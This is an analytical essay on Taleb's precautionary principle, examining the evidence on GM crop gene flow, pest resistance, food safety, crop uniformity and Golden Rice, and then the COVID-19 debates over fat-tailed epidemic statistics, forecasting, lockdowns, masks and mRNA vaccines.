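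Creeping bentgrass, a wind-pollinated perennial planted on golf courses, spreads easily. In Oregon, Lidia Watrud and colleagues (2004) traced pollen from fields of glyphosate-tolerant bentgrass. They found the transgene in seeds from test plants up to 21 kilometres away and from wild-growing plants up to 14 kilometres away. Three years after growers removed the fields, María Zapiola and colleagues found that 62 percent of the 585 bentgrass plants they tested in the area were glyphosate-tolerant.

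Canola, an oilseed, also escapes, partly because seed falls from trucks. Meredith Schafer and colleagues (2011) surveyed roadsides in North Dakota and found canola at 288 of 634 sites. At 231 of those, the plant they tested carried a transgene. Two plants each tolerated two weedkillers, a combination that no company had sold. In Quebec, Suzanne Warwick and colleagues followed hybrids between GM canola and a wild mustard. Their number fell from 85 of about 200 plants in 2002 to 5 of 200 in 2005, partly because the hybrids were less fertile. The transgene became rare but persisted in a few plants.

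Whether people can recall a gene depends mostly on the plant that carries it. Maize needs people to sow it, and the one serious attempt to recall a GM maize succeeded. In 2000, inspectors and campaigners found StarLink, a Bt maize that US regulators had approved only as animal feed, in taco shells. Growers had planted it on less than 1 percent of US maize land, yet companies had to recall hundreds of products. By 2008 StarLink had become so rare that the US government dropped its advice to keep testing for it. A more widely planted maize would have taken longer to remove, but nobody could remove GM bentgrass in the same way.

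A transgene becomes common in a wild population only if it helps the plants that carry it or if nearby crops keep supplying it. Allison Snow and colleagues (2003) found that a transgene can help. When they bred a Bt gene into wild sunflowers, the plants produced 55 percent more seeds at a site in Nebraska because insects damaged them less, though no company has sold Bt sunflowers.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2016) reviewed more than 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops*. Their committee found that transgenes had moved into wild relatives of crops but found no example of this harming the environment. Later research in Mexico by Valeria Vázquez-Barrios and colleagues (2021), however, showed that transgenes in wild cotton changed how the plants release nectar and, as a result, which ants live on them, a small and local ecological effect.

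### Resistant weeds and insects

The best-documented damage comes from evolution in pests. Weeds become resistant to weedkillers in the same way that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Glyphosate now fails against some populations of more than 50 weed species, and the National Academies called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Insects have adapted too. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues (2023) examined 73 cases in which researchers had monitored a pest's response to a Bt crop over time. Resistance had made the crop less effective in the field in 26 of them, while in 30 the pest was as vulnerable as before.

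Weeds' resistance to weedkillers fits part of the theory well. It spreads and is hard to reverse, and uniform farming speeds it up. It costs farmers money and pushes them towards other chemicals or more ploughing, but these harms fall far short of ruin. Weeds also evolved resistance to many other weedkillers long before GM crops existed.

Taleb and his co-authors say that herbicide-tolerant crops lead farmers to spray more, and that the residues end up in food. Charles cited an analysis of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, which found that GM crops had, on average, cut pesticide use by 37 percent and raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent. Taleb and his co-authors replied that the pesticide figure covered total use, not the amount sprayed directly on the crop, and that Bt plants contain an insecticide that cannot be washed off. The reply has some force,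 because the reduction came from insect-resistant crops, and herbicide-tolerant ones showed no clear fall. But one of Gelman's readers asked what the amount of pesticide in food has to do with a risk of ruin, and the authors have no good answer.

### Food safety and the cited studies of harm

Taleb and his co-authors also object that companies sell GM foods without testing them on people, and that the US Food and Drug Administration relies on the companies' own assurances. David Ropeik, a writer on risk, responds in an essay for Big Think that drugs are the only products routinely tested on humans, and that GM foods do go through animal tests and field trials. Both accounts are accurate. The agency reviews data that companies submit and does not run its own trials.

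The National Academies committee compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity and several other conditions in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM foods since the 1990s, with trends in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them. It found no differences that suggested GM foods were causing harm. A comparison this broad could miss a small effect but would be much less likely to miss one large enough to threaten a society, unless the effect took many decades to appear.

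Alison Van Eenennaam and Amy Young (2014) looked at health and productivity data covering more than 100 billion farm animals and found no decline after GM feed became common. This is strong evidence that GM feed does not poison animals quickly, but most of the animals were chickens that lived for only a few weeks, so the data are weak evidence against slow harm.

The studies of harm that Taleb and his co-authors cite are much weaker. They write that experiments link GM crops to "increased concentrations of neurotoxins in maternal blood". Their source is a survey in which Aziz Aris and Samuel Leblanc (2011) measured traces of weedkillers and Bt protein in the blood of 30 pregnant and 39 non-pregnant women in Quebec. Aris and Leblanc did not compare these women with people who ate no GM food, so they could not show an increase, and they did not measure anyone's health.

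Robin Mesnage and colleagues (2013) put two Bt proteins on human kidney cells in a dish. One protein killed cells at 100 parts per million, and the other had no effect. That dose is about 500,000 times the average concentration that Aris and Leblanc reported in pregnant women. Another cited study by the same group tested additives in weedkillers and involved no GM plant. In a third study, researchers gave mice large doses of whole Bt spores, which GM crops do not contain and which organic farmers spray on their fields.

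Ropeik accuses Taleb and his co-authors of citing a withdrawn paper by Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French biologist known for opposing GM crops. The best-known paper that fits this description, a 2012 feeding study on rats, is not in the final reference list, although two other papers from Séralini's group are. The more serious problem is that none of the cited studies is relevant to the risk of ruin. Taleb and his co-authors insist that their case needs no evidence of harm, so the studies could be removed without weakening it.

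### Is "GMO" a sensible category?

Charles asked what counts as a genetically modified organism, or GMO. Taleb and colleagues answered that it is one whose genes people have changed in a targeted way to produce an intended effect. Breeders choose plants by their visible traits and so change the genes only indirectly.

The Italian philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue considers the category "GMO" meaningless. He made the argument in *Nature Biotechnology* and restated it in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category*. His best examples are pairs of crops with similar traits. Scientists made the Amflora potato by inserting DNA, and made another potato with the same altered starch by causing random mutations and selecting among the results. Roundup Ready maize is a GMO, while Clearfield maize, which tolerates a different weedkiller,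 came from mutations. Tagliabue sees no reason to fear one crop in each pair and not the other.

Clearfield rice is a stronger example. It also came from mutation breeding, so it isn't a GMO under the usual legal definitions. It crossed with weedy rice in the southern United States, and the weeds became tolerant of the weedkiller farmers used against them. Taleb and his co-authors fear this kind of escape, but their definition doesn't cover Clearfield rice.

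Conventional breeding has also produced unsafe food. Tagliabue mentions a highly toxic potato called Lenape and an insect-resistant celery that gave people rashes when they handled it. He concludes that regulators should judge each new variety by its traits, whatever method produced it.

In their answer to Charles, the authors cite a 2004 ranking by the US National Academies of twelve ways to change a plant, ordered by how likely each is to have unintended genetic effects. Three of the four riskiest methods were forms of genetic engineering, which the authors treat as support for their case, but the riskiest was mutation breeding. One form of engineering, which uses a bacterium to transfer a gene from a closely related species, ranked as less risky than ordinary crossing between such species. The ranking supports a distinction between large and small genetic changes more than one between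 engineering and breeding.

Taleb and colleagues reply that mutation breeding mostly makes small changes and that plants with many harmful mutations tend to fail visibly, whereas an engineer can keep a plant healthy while introducing a danger that nobody notices. They also say that no amount of selection would put a fish gene in a tomato. (A company tested tomatoes with a flounder gene in the early 1990s but never sold them.) But genes do cross between distant species in nature. Tina Kyndt and colleagues (2015) found bacterial DNA in all 291 cultivated sweet potatoes they tested. Taleb and colleagues answer that such natural transfers have survived long selection. That is a fair answer for sweet potatoes, but it gives no reason to trust a mutation-bred variety from ten years ago.

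The European Union moved closer to Tagliabue's position in June 2026, when its Parliament approved the law on *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). These techniques edit a plant's own genes or add genes from plants it could breed with. Regulators will judge the finished plant by its genetic characteristics instead of the method used to make it, according to the Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026). Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and regulators will treat them much like ordinary crops. Category 2 covers the rest and has stricter rules. Crops with genes from unrelated species, such as Bt maize, stay under the older GM law.

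An annex to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* lists traits that keep a plant out of category 1. Under the political agreement of December 2025, these were tolerance to weedkillers and production of a known insecticide, the two traits that led to the resistant weeds and insects. The regulation also requires labels on category 1 seed, which would help growers trace a variety that went wrong. Organic farmers may not use the new techniques, and countries may ban growing category 2 plants, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. The rules will apply from 2028.

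Under Taleb and his co-authors' definition, a category 1 plant is still a GMO because someone changed it on purpose. Yet if a random mutation had produced the same DNA, the plant and its effects on ecosystems and those who eat it would be identical. The remaining difference is how quickly seed companies can develop such plants and sell them everywhere, which also matters for conventional varieties.

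### Uniform crops and the blight of 1970

The best example of a widely planted trait that failed comes from conventional breeding. To make hybrid maize seed, growers cross two lines, and workers used to pull the pollen-bearing tassels off one of them by hand. In the 1950s, seed companies avoided this work by adopting a natural trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stops a plant from making pollen. By 1970 about 85 percent of US maize carried it. That year a new strain of a fungus spread across the country, and its toxin was especially damaging to plants with the trait. Farmers lost about 15 percent of the national crop, worth roughly $1 billion. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that plants with this trait were unusually prone to the disease.

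Wayne Parrott, a plant geneticist at the University of Georgia, argues on his lab's website that a global failure is almost impossible because no crop variety grows everywhere. Breeders have to adapt each one to the local temperature, day length and soil. He is right about varieties, but the US maize blight spread because many different hybrids shared a single trait that breeders had put into them, so counting varieties would have made the crop look much more diverse than it was.

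Genetic engineering can extend this kind of uniformity across species. The Texas trait could exist only in maize, but companies have put the same gene for glyphosate tolerance into soybeans, maize, cotton, canola and sugar beet. A disease that could exploit the protein made by that gene might threaten several crops at once. Nobody has found such a disease, and a fungus that attacks maize usually can't live on soybeans. Still, this is a more specific reason for concern than any that Taleb and his co-authors give.

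Parrott also writes that epidemics causing widespread crop failure disappeared decades ago, and that farmers can spray until breeders develop resistant varieties. This is too confident, because no spray controls the soil fungus behind Panama disease, which destroyed the main export banana in the mid-twentieth century. A newer strain is now attacking its replacement, the Cavendish, whose plants are all clones. In 2024, Australia approved a Cavendish banana with a resistance gene from a wild banana, so in this case gene transfer may reduce a danger that uniformity created.

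In 1970 the blight destroyed 15 percent of the national maize crop. Since 85 percent of the maize carried the trait, the loss on those fields was about 18 percent. If only a quarter of the maize had carried it, the same rate of damage would have destroyed about 4 percent of the national crop, and the fungus would probably have spread more slowly. A limit on the share of a crop that may carry any one trait would fit Taleb's advice to cap the possible loss, and it would work for both engineered and conventional traits.

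The two sides are closer on monoculture than their tone suggests. Taleb and his co-authors list it as a separate source of systemic risk, and they told Charles that people should replace it with more diverse farming. They hold that genetic engineering adds greatly to the danger, but the record includes a large failure caused by uniformity in crops that were not engineered, and no comparable failure caused by engineering.

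### Is there a path from a crop gene to ruin?

For an escaped gene to ruin the natural world, several things would have to happen in turn.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The gene leaves the farm | Common in some crops, such as bentgrass and canola |
| It persists in wild plants | Yes in wild cotton; it became rare in Quebec's mustard |
| It gives its carriers an advantage | Yes in the experiment with Bt sunflowers |
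| The carriers badly damage an ecosystem | No known case |
| The damage spreads across continents and cannot be reversed | No known case or mechanism |

The first three steps of the chain are stronger than many critics allow. Supporters have only analogies for the later steps. Invasive species show that a plant can transform a region, but a wild sunflower with better protection from insects still needs the same climate and soil as other sunflowers.

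For the food supply to collapse, several staple crops would also have to fail around the world, for longer than stored grain would last and faster than growers could change their seed. After the blight of 1970, seed companies went back to removing tassels by hand, and in 1971 US farmers harvested a record maize crop. Wheat and rice, which feed more people directly than any other crops, are still almost entirely non-GM.

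Taleb and his co-authors deny that they need to describe a path from genetically modified crops to ruin. They told Charles that many of the citations he wanted fell under the "carpenter fallacy", their comparison of biologists to the makers of roulette wheels. They are right that biologists have no special training in rare disasters. But the mathematics of repeated bets applies only if ruin is a possible outcome, and they rely on biology to argue that it is. Other people can check their claims about wild relatives, selection and plant chemistry.

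Ropeik questions their remark that forest fires stay small compared with the globe, and notes that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the whole planet by about half a degree for two years. The authors mention volcanoes elsewhere as a possible cause of mass extinctions, so the slip doesn't refute their argument, but it shows why experts on a system need to check a general argument about it.

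In his article for The NESS, Novella applies Taleb's account of fragility to the crops themselves. He compares each new GM crop to a fall of one foot, and a hundred such falls do less harm than one fall of a hundred feet. This answers the claim that small harms from many crops must add up to a disaster. The repetition argument, however, is about the chance that one of the releases causes a very large harm. Novella's comparison works only if no crop gene can cause such a harm, which is the point in dispute.

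Nobody has yet described a credible path from a crop gene to global ruin, and the argument needs at least an outline of one. Without it, the reasoning applies equally to any new variety that farmers plant widely. Taleb and his co-authors exempt conventional breeding because of its long record, but the Texas trait failed after less than twenty years of wide use. What remains of their case supports slower adoption and more diverse planting. It also supports special care with plants like bentgrass, and even more care with organisms designed to spread through wild populations.

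### Famine and Golden Rice

Supporters of GM crops often say that the world needs them to prevent hunger. *The Precautionary Principle* compares this argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. The paper attributes hunger to bad economic and agricultural policies. It notes that the United States turns more than 40 percent of its maize into ethanol fuel, and estimates that this maize could feed about two-thirds of a billion people.

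Daily Maverick replies that governments can both cut ethanol subsidies and allow GM crops, and that the comparison with Russian roulette assumes a danger that nobody has found. Both replies are sound. Novella adds that a ban has its own dangers, since farmers without GM crops might need more land or chemicals to grow the same amount of food. The size of the benefit is less certain than supporters often claim. The National Academies found that GM crops had protected harvests from insects, but saw no sign in national US data that the crops had made yields rise faster than before.

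The most disputed case is Golden Rice. Scientists added one gene from maize and one from a bacterium so that its grains would contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Taleb and his co-authors prefer to fortify ordinary foods with the vitamin, and they argue that an error in a new technology could do far more harm than its success would do good. They also question the motives of the agribusinesses that promote the rice, and they criticise researchers who fed it to Chinese children without proper consent.

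According to Daily Maverick, the companies that owned the relevant patents allowed free humanitarian use of them. Ropeik calls the treatment of the Chinese children horrible but irrelevant to the argument about ruin. He also notes that if no benefit can outweigh a risk of ruin, the authors did not need to dispute the benefits of Golden Rice.

Preferring other sources of vitamin A is reasonable where they reach the children who need them. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of the delay to Golden Rice. They assumed that the rice was ready in the early 2000s, but the first version contained little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded poorly in field trials.

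Golden Rice is also unlikely to cause ruin. Rice mostly fertilises itself, so its genes travel less than those of bentgrass. Beta-carotene in the grain gives a wild plant no obvious advantage, so the chain would probably stop at the third step.

The Philippines permitted commercial planting of Golden Rice in 2021. In April 2024, the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant in a case brought by Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG. Bautista reported in *CA stops GMO production* that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. An amended ruling that August kept the order against both crops in place, according to the Inquirer.

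The judges' phrase comes from the Rio Declaration, and the Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) accuses them of misreading it. The Rio text rules out one excuse for delay but does not require a ban. Philippine law goes further, because under the country's rules for environmental cases judges must give the benefit of the doubt to people's right to a healthy environment. The type of order the court issued requires a threat to people in at least two cities or provinces, a much lower threshold than global ruin.

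PhilRice, the government institute that developed the Philippine varieties of Golden Rice, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban was in force, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Meanwhile, Philippine farmers were growing GM maize on 741,000 hectares.

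ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Philippines approved another GM rice for planting, this one enriched with iron and zinc. Its developers, PhilRice and the International Rice Research Institute, intend it to supply 30 to 50 percent of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant or nursing mothers need. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that the MASIPAG network wants the government to suspend planting and publish the safety documents. MASIPAG warns of weak monitoring and of corporate crops replacing traditional seed, and it argues that higher wages would do more to reduce malnutrition.

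## Pandemic precaution and the test of COVID-19

Taleb and his co-authors used their precautionary rule to argue for restraint with crops. A new infectious disease keeps spreading unless people stop it, so the same rule supports fast and costly action. On January 26, 2020, three of the five authors applied it to the new coronavirus from Wuhan. *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) called for limits on people's movements while scientists still knew little about the virus.

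The known outbreak was small around January 28, with about 4,500 infections and 100 deaths, according to *What Makes This Coronavirus Different* (2020). Researchers at Imperial College London put R₀, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, at 2.6, with a range from 1.5 to 3.5. China had restricted travel for tens of millions of people, but the virus had already reached many countries. Nobody was sure whether people without symptoms could pass it on. If such people could, checking travellers' temperatures at ports might not work.

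### The case for acting early

Norman and colleagues argued that past epidemics were a poor guide because people now travel far more. A very deadly strain often kills its hosts before it can reach new ones, and dies out locally. Bar-Yam and Erik Rauch had found in earlier modelling that enough long-distance travel removes this limit. Norman and colleagues warned that the world was close to the point where extinction becomes certain, but did not estimate how close.

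It also said that early estimates of R₀ were too low, because a few "superspreaders" cause many of the infections. *A Novel Coronavirus Emerging in China* (2020), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, noted that one traveller with MERS, a related disease, had led to 186 cases in South Korea. If 99 of every 100 patients infect one person each and the hundredth infects 100, the average is about 2, but a study of 20 patients has an 82 percent chance of missing every superspreader and estimating the average at 1. However, outbreaks that attract attention tend to have spread unusually fast at first, which can make estimates too high.

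Norman and colleagues expected early estimates of the death rate to be too low as well, because deaths lag behind infections. They didn't mention that doctors miss many mild cases, which pushes the estimates up. The January counts imply a death rate of about 2.2 percent, while most later estimates for the period before vaccines were below 1 percent of those infected. The note's claim that practically all the uncertainty made the problem worse was therefore too strong.

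The paper predicted that mass infection would overwhelm contact tracing and the isolation of individual patients. It recommended that governments cut contacts between whole communities, and that people change their behaviour and watch for cases locally. It acknowledged that reducing mobility would have a cost, but warned that failing to do so would "eventually cost everything", in that outbreak or a later one.

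Governments have reason to act quickly even without that threat of ruin. If infections double every three days, a government that waits a week has about five times as many to control. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits could therefore support early limits on travel, although Norman and colleagues said such comparisons "must not be used" here.

### How large can epidemics become?

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (*Nature Physics*, 2020), Cirillo and Taleb looked for evidence of fat tails in 2,500 years of epidemics. They collected 72 that had killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which had killed about 133,500 people at the time. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone killed 137.5 million, almost two-fifths of the total.

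Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62 for epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. At any exponent of 1 or less, the theoretical mean death toll is infinite. The average toll of real epidemics therefore never stabilizes, because a larger epidemic eventually occurs and dominates the total.

But no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb handle this limit by replacing each death toll y with

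z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll counted and H is the world population, 7.7 billion. This hardly changes the recorded epidemics. The Black Death's toll becomes 138.7 million. An imaginary toll of 7 billion would become about 18.5 billion, and as y approaches the whole population, z grows without limit. They fit an unbounded curve to the new values and then convert it back. The resulting "shadow mean" for large epidemics is 20.1 million deaths, against a plain average of 13.9 million, and for all epidemics in the data it is about 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

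The expected loss is therefore finite despite the infinite mean, but it depends heavily on the largest possible death toll. If tolls above 200,000 followed a simple Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.62, up to the whole world population, they would average about 18 million. If no disease could kill more than a tenth of humanity, the average would be about 7 million. No epidemic in the data comes near either limit, so we can't tell from them which average is closer to the truth.

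The exponent is also uncertain. Its standard error suggests a plausible range of about 0.4 to 1.7, and the mean is finite for values above 1. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that with more data the mean might turn out to be finite, but they expect the variance to remain infinite.

The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). He found that a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fitted them at least as well as a power law. A log-normal distribution has a finite mean. Under a true power law, the exponent should stay about the same wherever the tail is cut off, but Corral's estimate rose from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and passed 1 for the very largest. When he simulated sets of 72 log-normal epidemics, he couldn't tell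 their statistics from the real ones.

Even so, a power law described the 21 largest epidemics adequately, and Corral thinks there are theoretical reasons to expect one. An outbreak soon dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If the average is above one, the outbreak grows until people react, which may push the average down towards one. In a simple model, outbreak sizes have a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.5 when that average is exactly one.

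Corral reserves "fat-tailed" for power laws, but a log-normal this broad is fat-tailed in the looser sense that one event can dominate the total. In 2020 he calculated the expected final death toll of an epidemic that had already killed a million people. The historical cases gave an average of 21 million, and the log-normal gave 109 million, which he considered exaggerated. Reported COVID-19 deaths reached about 7 million, while the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Both the power law and the log-normal justify preparing for extremes, so Corral's criticism weakens the claim that the mean is infinite much more than it weakens the case for precaution.

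Missing data matter more. The list has only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. Corral names ten Spanish epidemics that the list omits, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by changing each death toll by up to 20 percent and by removing up to seven epidemics at random, and the estimated mean stayed infinite. But removing entries at random can't correct a list that systematically leaves out certain places and periods.

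In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Cripps and Tanner (2020) accused Cirillo and Taleb of "astounding selection bias" for leaving out unrecorded outbreaks, thousands of which they think may each have killed more than 1,000 people. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) answered that studying extremes requires selecting extremes, and that missing small epidemics don't affect the tail.

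That is right about the tail's shape but not about the chance that a new outbreak will end up in it. In the data, 18 of the 72 epidemics, or one in four, killed at least a million people. Adding another 1,000 outbreaks that each killed more than 1,000 people but far fewer than a million would lower that share to below 2 percent.

### What forecasts can do

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner mainly wanted to show how badly epidemic forecasts had done. New York's governor cited projections that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds. Ioannidis and colleagues note that hospitals had 18,569 COVID-19 patients on April 10, 2020, when the number in intensive care first fell. Another model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. The researchers blamed poor early data and the assumption that everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else, among other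 causes.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied that a single number is the wrong kind of forecast, even if it proves accurate. Small errors in a growth rate become large errors in the outcome. If infections grow by 15 percent a day, compounded continuously, one case becomes 90 in 30 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 20 percent, the average outcome is 212 cases, although the average rate is still 15 percent. Taleb uses this to explain how growth rates can have thin tails while the resulting death tolls have fat tails.

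They added that warnings change behaviour, so a forecast of full hospitals may keep the hospitals from filling. This explains some of the failures, but Ioannidis and colleagues also found models that failed to predict the next day's deaths, when people had had no time to react.

Ioannidis and colleagues objected that serious modellers forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities rather than a single number. Gelman sided with Taleb in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), calling point forecasts "close to useless" and forecasts of whole distributions "really hard". He also recalled that Ioannidis had estimated in April that there would be fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season, an error Ioannidis later acknowledged.

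Later studies support Gelman. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases. While three of the waves were growing, when planners most needed forecasts, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two-thirds of the models that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published did no better than assuming that cases would stay the same. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) found in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* that 140 British experts surveyed in April 2020 were more accurate than the public but still substantially underestimated what was coming.

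The two sides then disagreed about how to act without reliable forecasts. In an early version of the reply, Taleb (2020) wrote that any uncertainty should lead people to take "the most paranoid route", much as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane. The journal version limits this advice to serious uncertainty "under some conditions" and acknowledges that some claims of risk are frivolous.

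Ioannidis and colleagues answered that a long lockdown, unlike leaving the plane, does serious harm. They compared such a lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They also argued that planning for the worst case should cover the measures as well as the virus, and cited a projection that prolonged lockdown could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. The World Health Organization later estimated that disruption during the pandemic had caused almost half a million extra tuberculosis deaths from 2020 to 2022. That figure doesn't separate the effects of lockdowns from those of the pandemic itself, but it shows that the concern was reasonable.

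Both sides conceded a good deal. Ioannidis and colleagues called early "better-safe-than-sorry" responses legitimate and said that an immediate lockdown makes sense when 50 million deaths are possible. In the final version, they added that methods based on extremes may be useful before an outbreak and in its early stages. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo conceded that lockdowns can do lasting damage and restrict personal freedom excessively. They described lockdowns as a consequence of failing to quarantine travellers and monitor borders in time.

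The two groups still differed about when to relax precautions. Taleb and colleagues held that learning more about a disease doesn't make its tail thinner, partly because viruses mutate. Ioannidis and colleagues wanted governments to drop extreme scenarios as evidence came in, and they have the better argument. A virus that kills 1 percent of the people it infects would kill 77 million people if it infected all 7.7 billion once. That would be a terrible loss, but it is far below the tolls that make the theoretical mean so large. Mutation is a reason to keep watching the virus, but it doesn't justify ignoring what scientists have learned about it.

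### Are probabilities any use for rare disasters?

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo also called "superforecasting" a "masquerade", attacking the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on people who are unusually good at predicting events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the research had never aimed to measure the risk of extreme disasters. US intelligence agencies had sponsored it to improve short-term forecasts of events with a likelihood between about 10 and 90 percent.

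They proposed that forecasters work on giving more true warnings for the same number of false alarms, while policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In their illustration, a warning system that catches 84 percent of real threats raises a false alarm in 50 percent of cases without a threat if superforecasters run it, and in 67 percent if ordinary forecasters do. On this view, Taleb's precaution means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer disasters.

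Tetlock and colleagues conceded that their methods may lose nearly all their power as events become rarer. In return, they wanted Taleb to admit that precaution relies on unstated probabilities, because without them people would have to act on every frightening story.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the compromise. They argued that the chance of passing a threshold says too little about the loss beyond it. If P(x) is the chance of more than x deaths, the expected deaths from events above a threshold K are

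K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, from K to ∞.

A forecaster who multiplies the threshold by the probability of passing it gets only the first term. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.16, the second term is 6.25 times as large as the first, and at an exponent of 1 or less it is infinite. A change in the distribution can lower the probability of passing the threshold while raising the expected loss.

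The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't make the probability useless. If the possible sizes of a pandemic stay the same and the chance of one rises from 1 to 10 percent, the expected loss rises tenfold. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president would have done differently after such a change in late 2019. Taleb, Richman and colleagues doubt that decision-makers can do much with small changes, such as from 15 to 17 percent. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address a rise from 1 to 10 percent. They also don't answer the complaint about unstated probabilities.

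### Masks, borders and lockdowns

The two sides gave surprisingly similar practical advice. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo wanted to prevent superspreading events, quarantine travellers from distant places and use cheap measures such as masks. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner also supported masks in suitable settings, fewer mass gatherings and less unnecessary travel. They put more weight on testing and on protecting nursing homes, whose residents accounted for about half the deaths in Europe and the United States.

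Taleb's case for masks is that their benefits are nonlinear. If each mask blocks half the virus and both people wear one, only a quarter gets through. If the chance of infection also falls faster than the dose, the benefit is even larger. Taleb and his co-authors claimed that governments could have saved most of the trillions they spent if they had understood this.

Trials suggest a smaller benefit. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in a trial covering 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. Mask use rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. Higher use might have had a larger effect, but the result supports masks only as a cheap precaution alongside other measures.

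Travel limits mostly delay the spread of a disease. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that the ban on travel from Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days, because the virus had already spread, but that it reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by almost 80 percent until mid-February. New Zealand, which closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, did much better. Michael Plank and colleagues (2025) found that deaths there from 2020 to 2023 were only about 0.7 percent above the expected number. But New Zealand is a remote island country, and closing its border early did not spare it the more drastic measure of a strict lockdown.

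The best recent evidence on the timing of lockdowns comes from the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry. It reported in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, 48 percent of the total. It also said that even earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, which is close to what Taleb and his co-authors had argued in 2020. The death figure comes from a model, so its precision is doubtful, but the conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives follows from the way infections multiply.

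The inquiry also found that lockdowns had disrupted childhood and delayed treatment for other illnesses. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about a third of a school year's learning during the pandemic. Such harms build up while schools stay closed, so they are a stronger argument against long measures than against early ones.

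### Did the rule forbid the new vaccines?

The 2014 paper had exempted vaccination from the rule. In December 2020, governments began giving people vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which cells use to make a viral protein. No vaccine of this type had been in general use. Taleb publicly supported the vaccines, while some opponents cited his rule as an argument against them.

They had a point about consistency. The mRNA vaccines were newer than GM maize, which Taleb and his co-authors treat as a systemic health risk, and reached a large part of humanity within two years. In the main Pfizer–BioNTech trial, about 21,700 people received the vaccine, with a typical follow-up of two months. By the 3/n rule, a trial of that size can rule out only harms more common than about 1 in 7,000, and it can't rule out harms that take years to appear. The trial did not reveal myocarditis, an inflammation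 of the heart, which later affected roughly 1 in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after the second dose.

However, if "systemic" means that harm can spread by itself, the vaccines don't belong in the quadrant where the rule applies. Vaccine mRNA breaks down in the body and doesn't copy itself or pass to other people. Health services also vaccinated the groups at highest risk first and could stop the rollout at any time. Several countries changed their advice for young men once they knew about the risk of myocarditis.

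Refusing the vaccine also carried risk, because most unvaccinated people would eventually catch the virus, which was also new, had unknown long-term effects and, unlike the vaccine, spread by itself. Anyone who demanded near-certainty about long-term safety had even more reason to reject infection than vaccination. The comparison was much closer for a healthy teenager than for an 80-year-old, but this was an ordinary weighing of individual risks.

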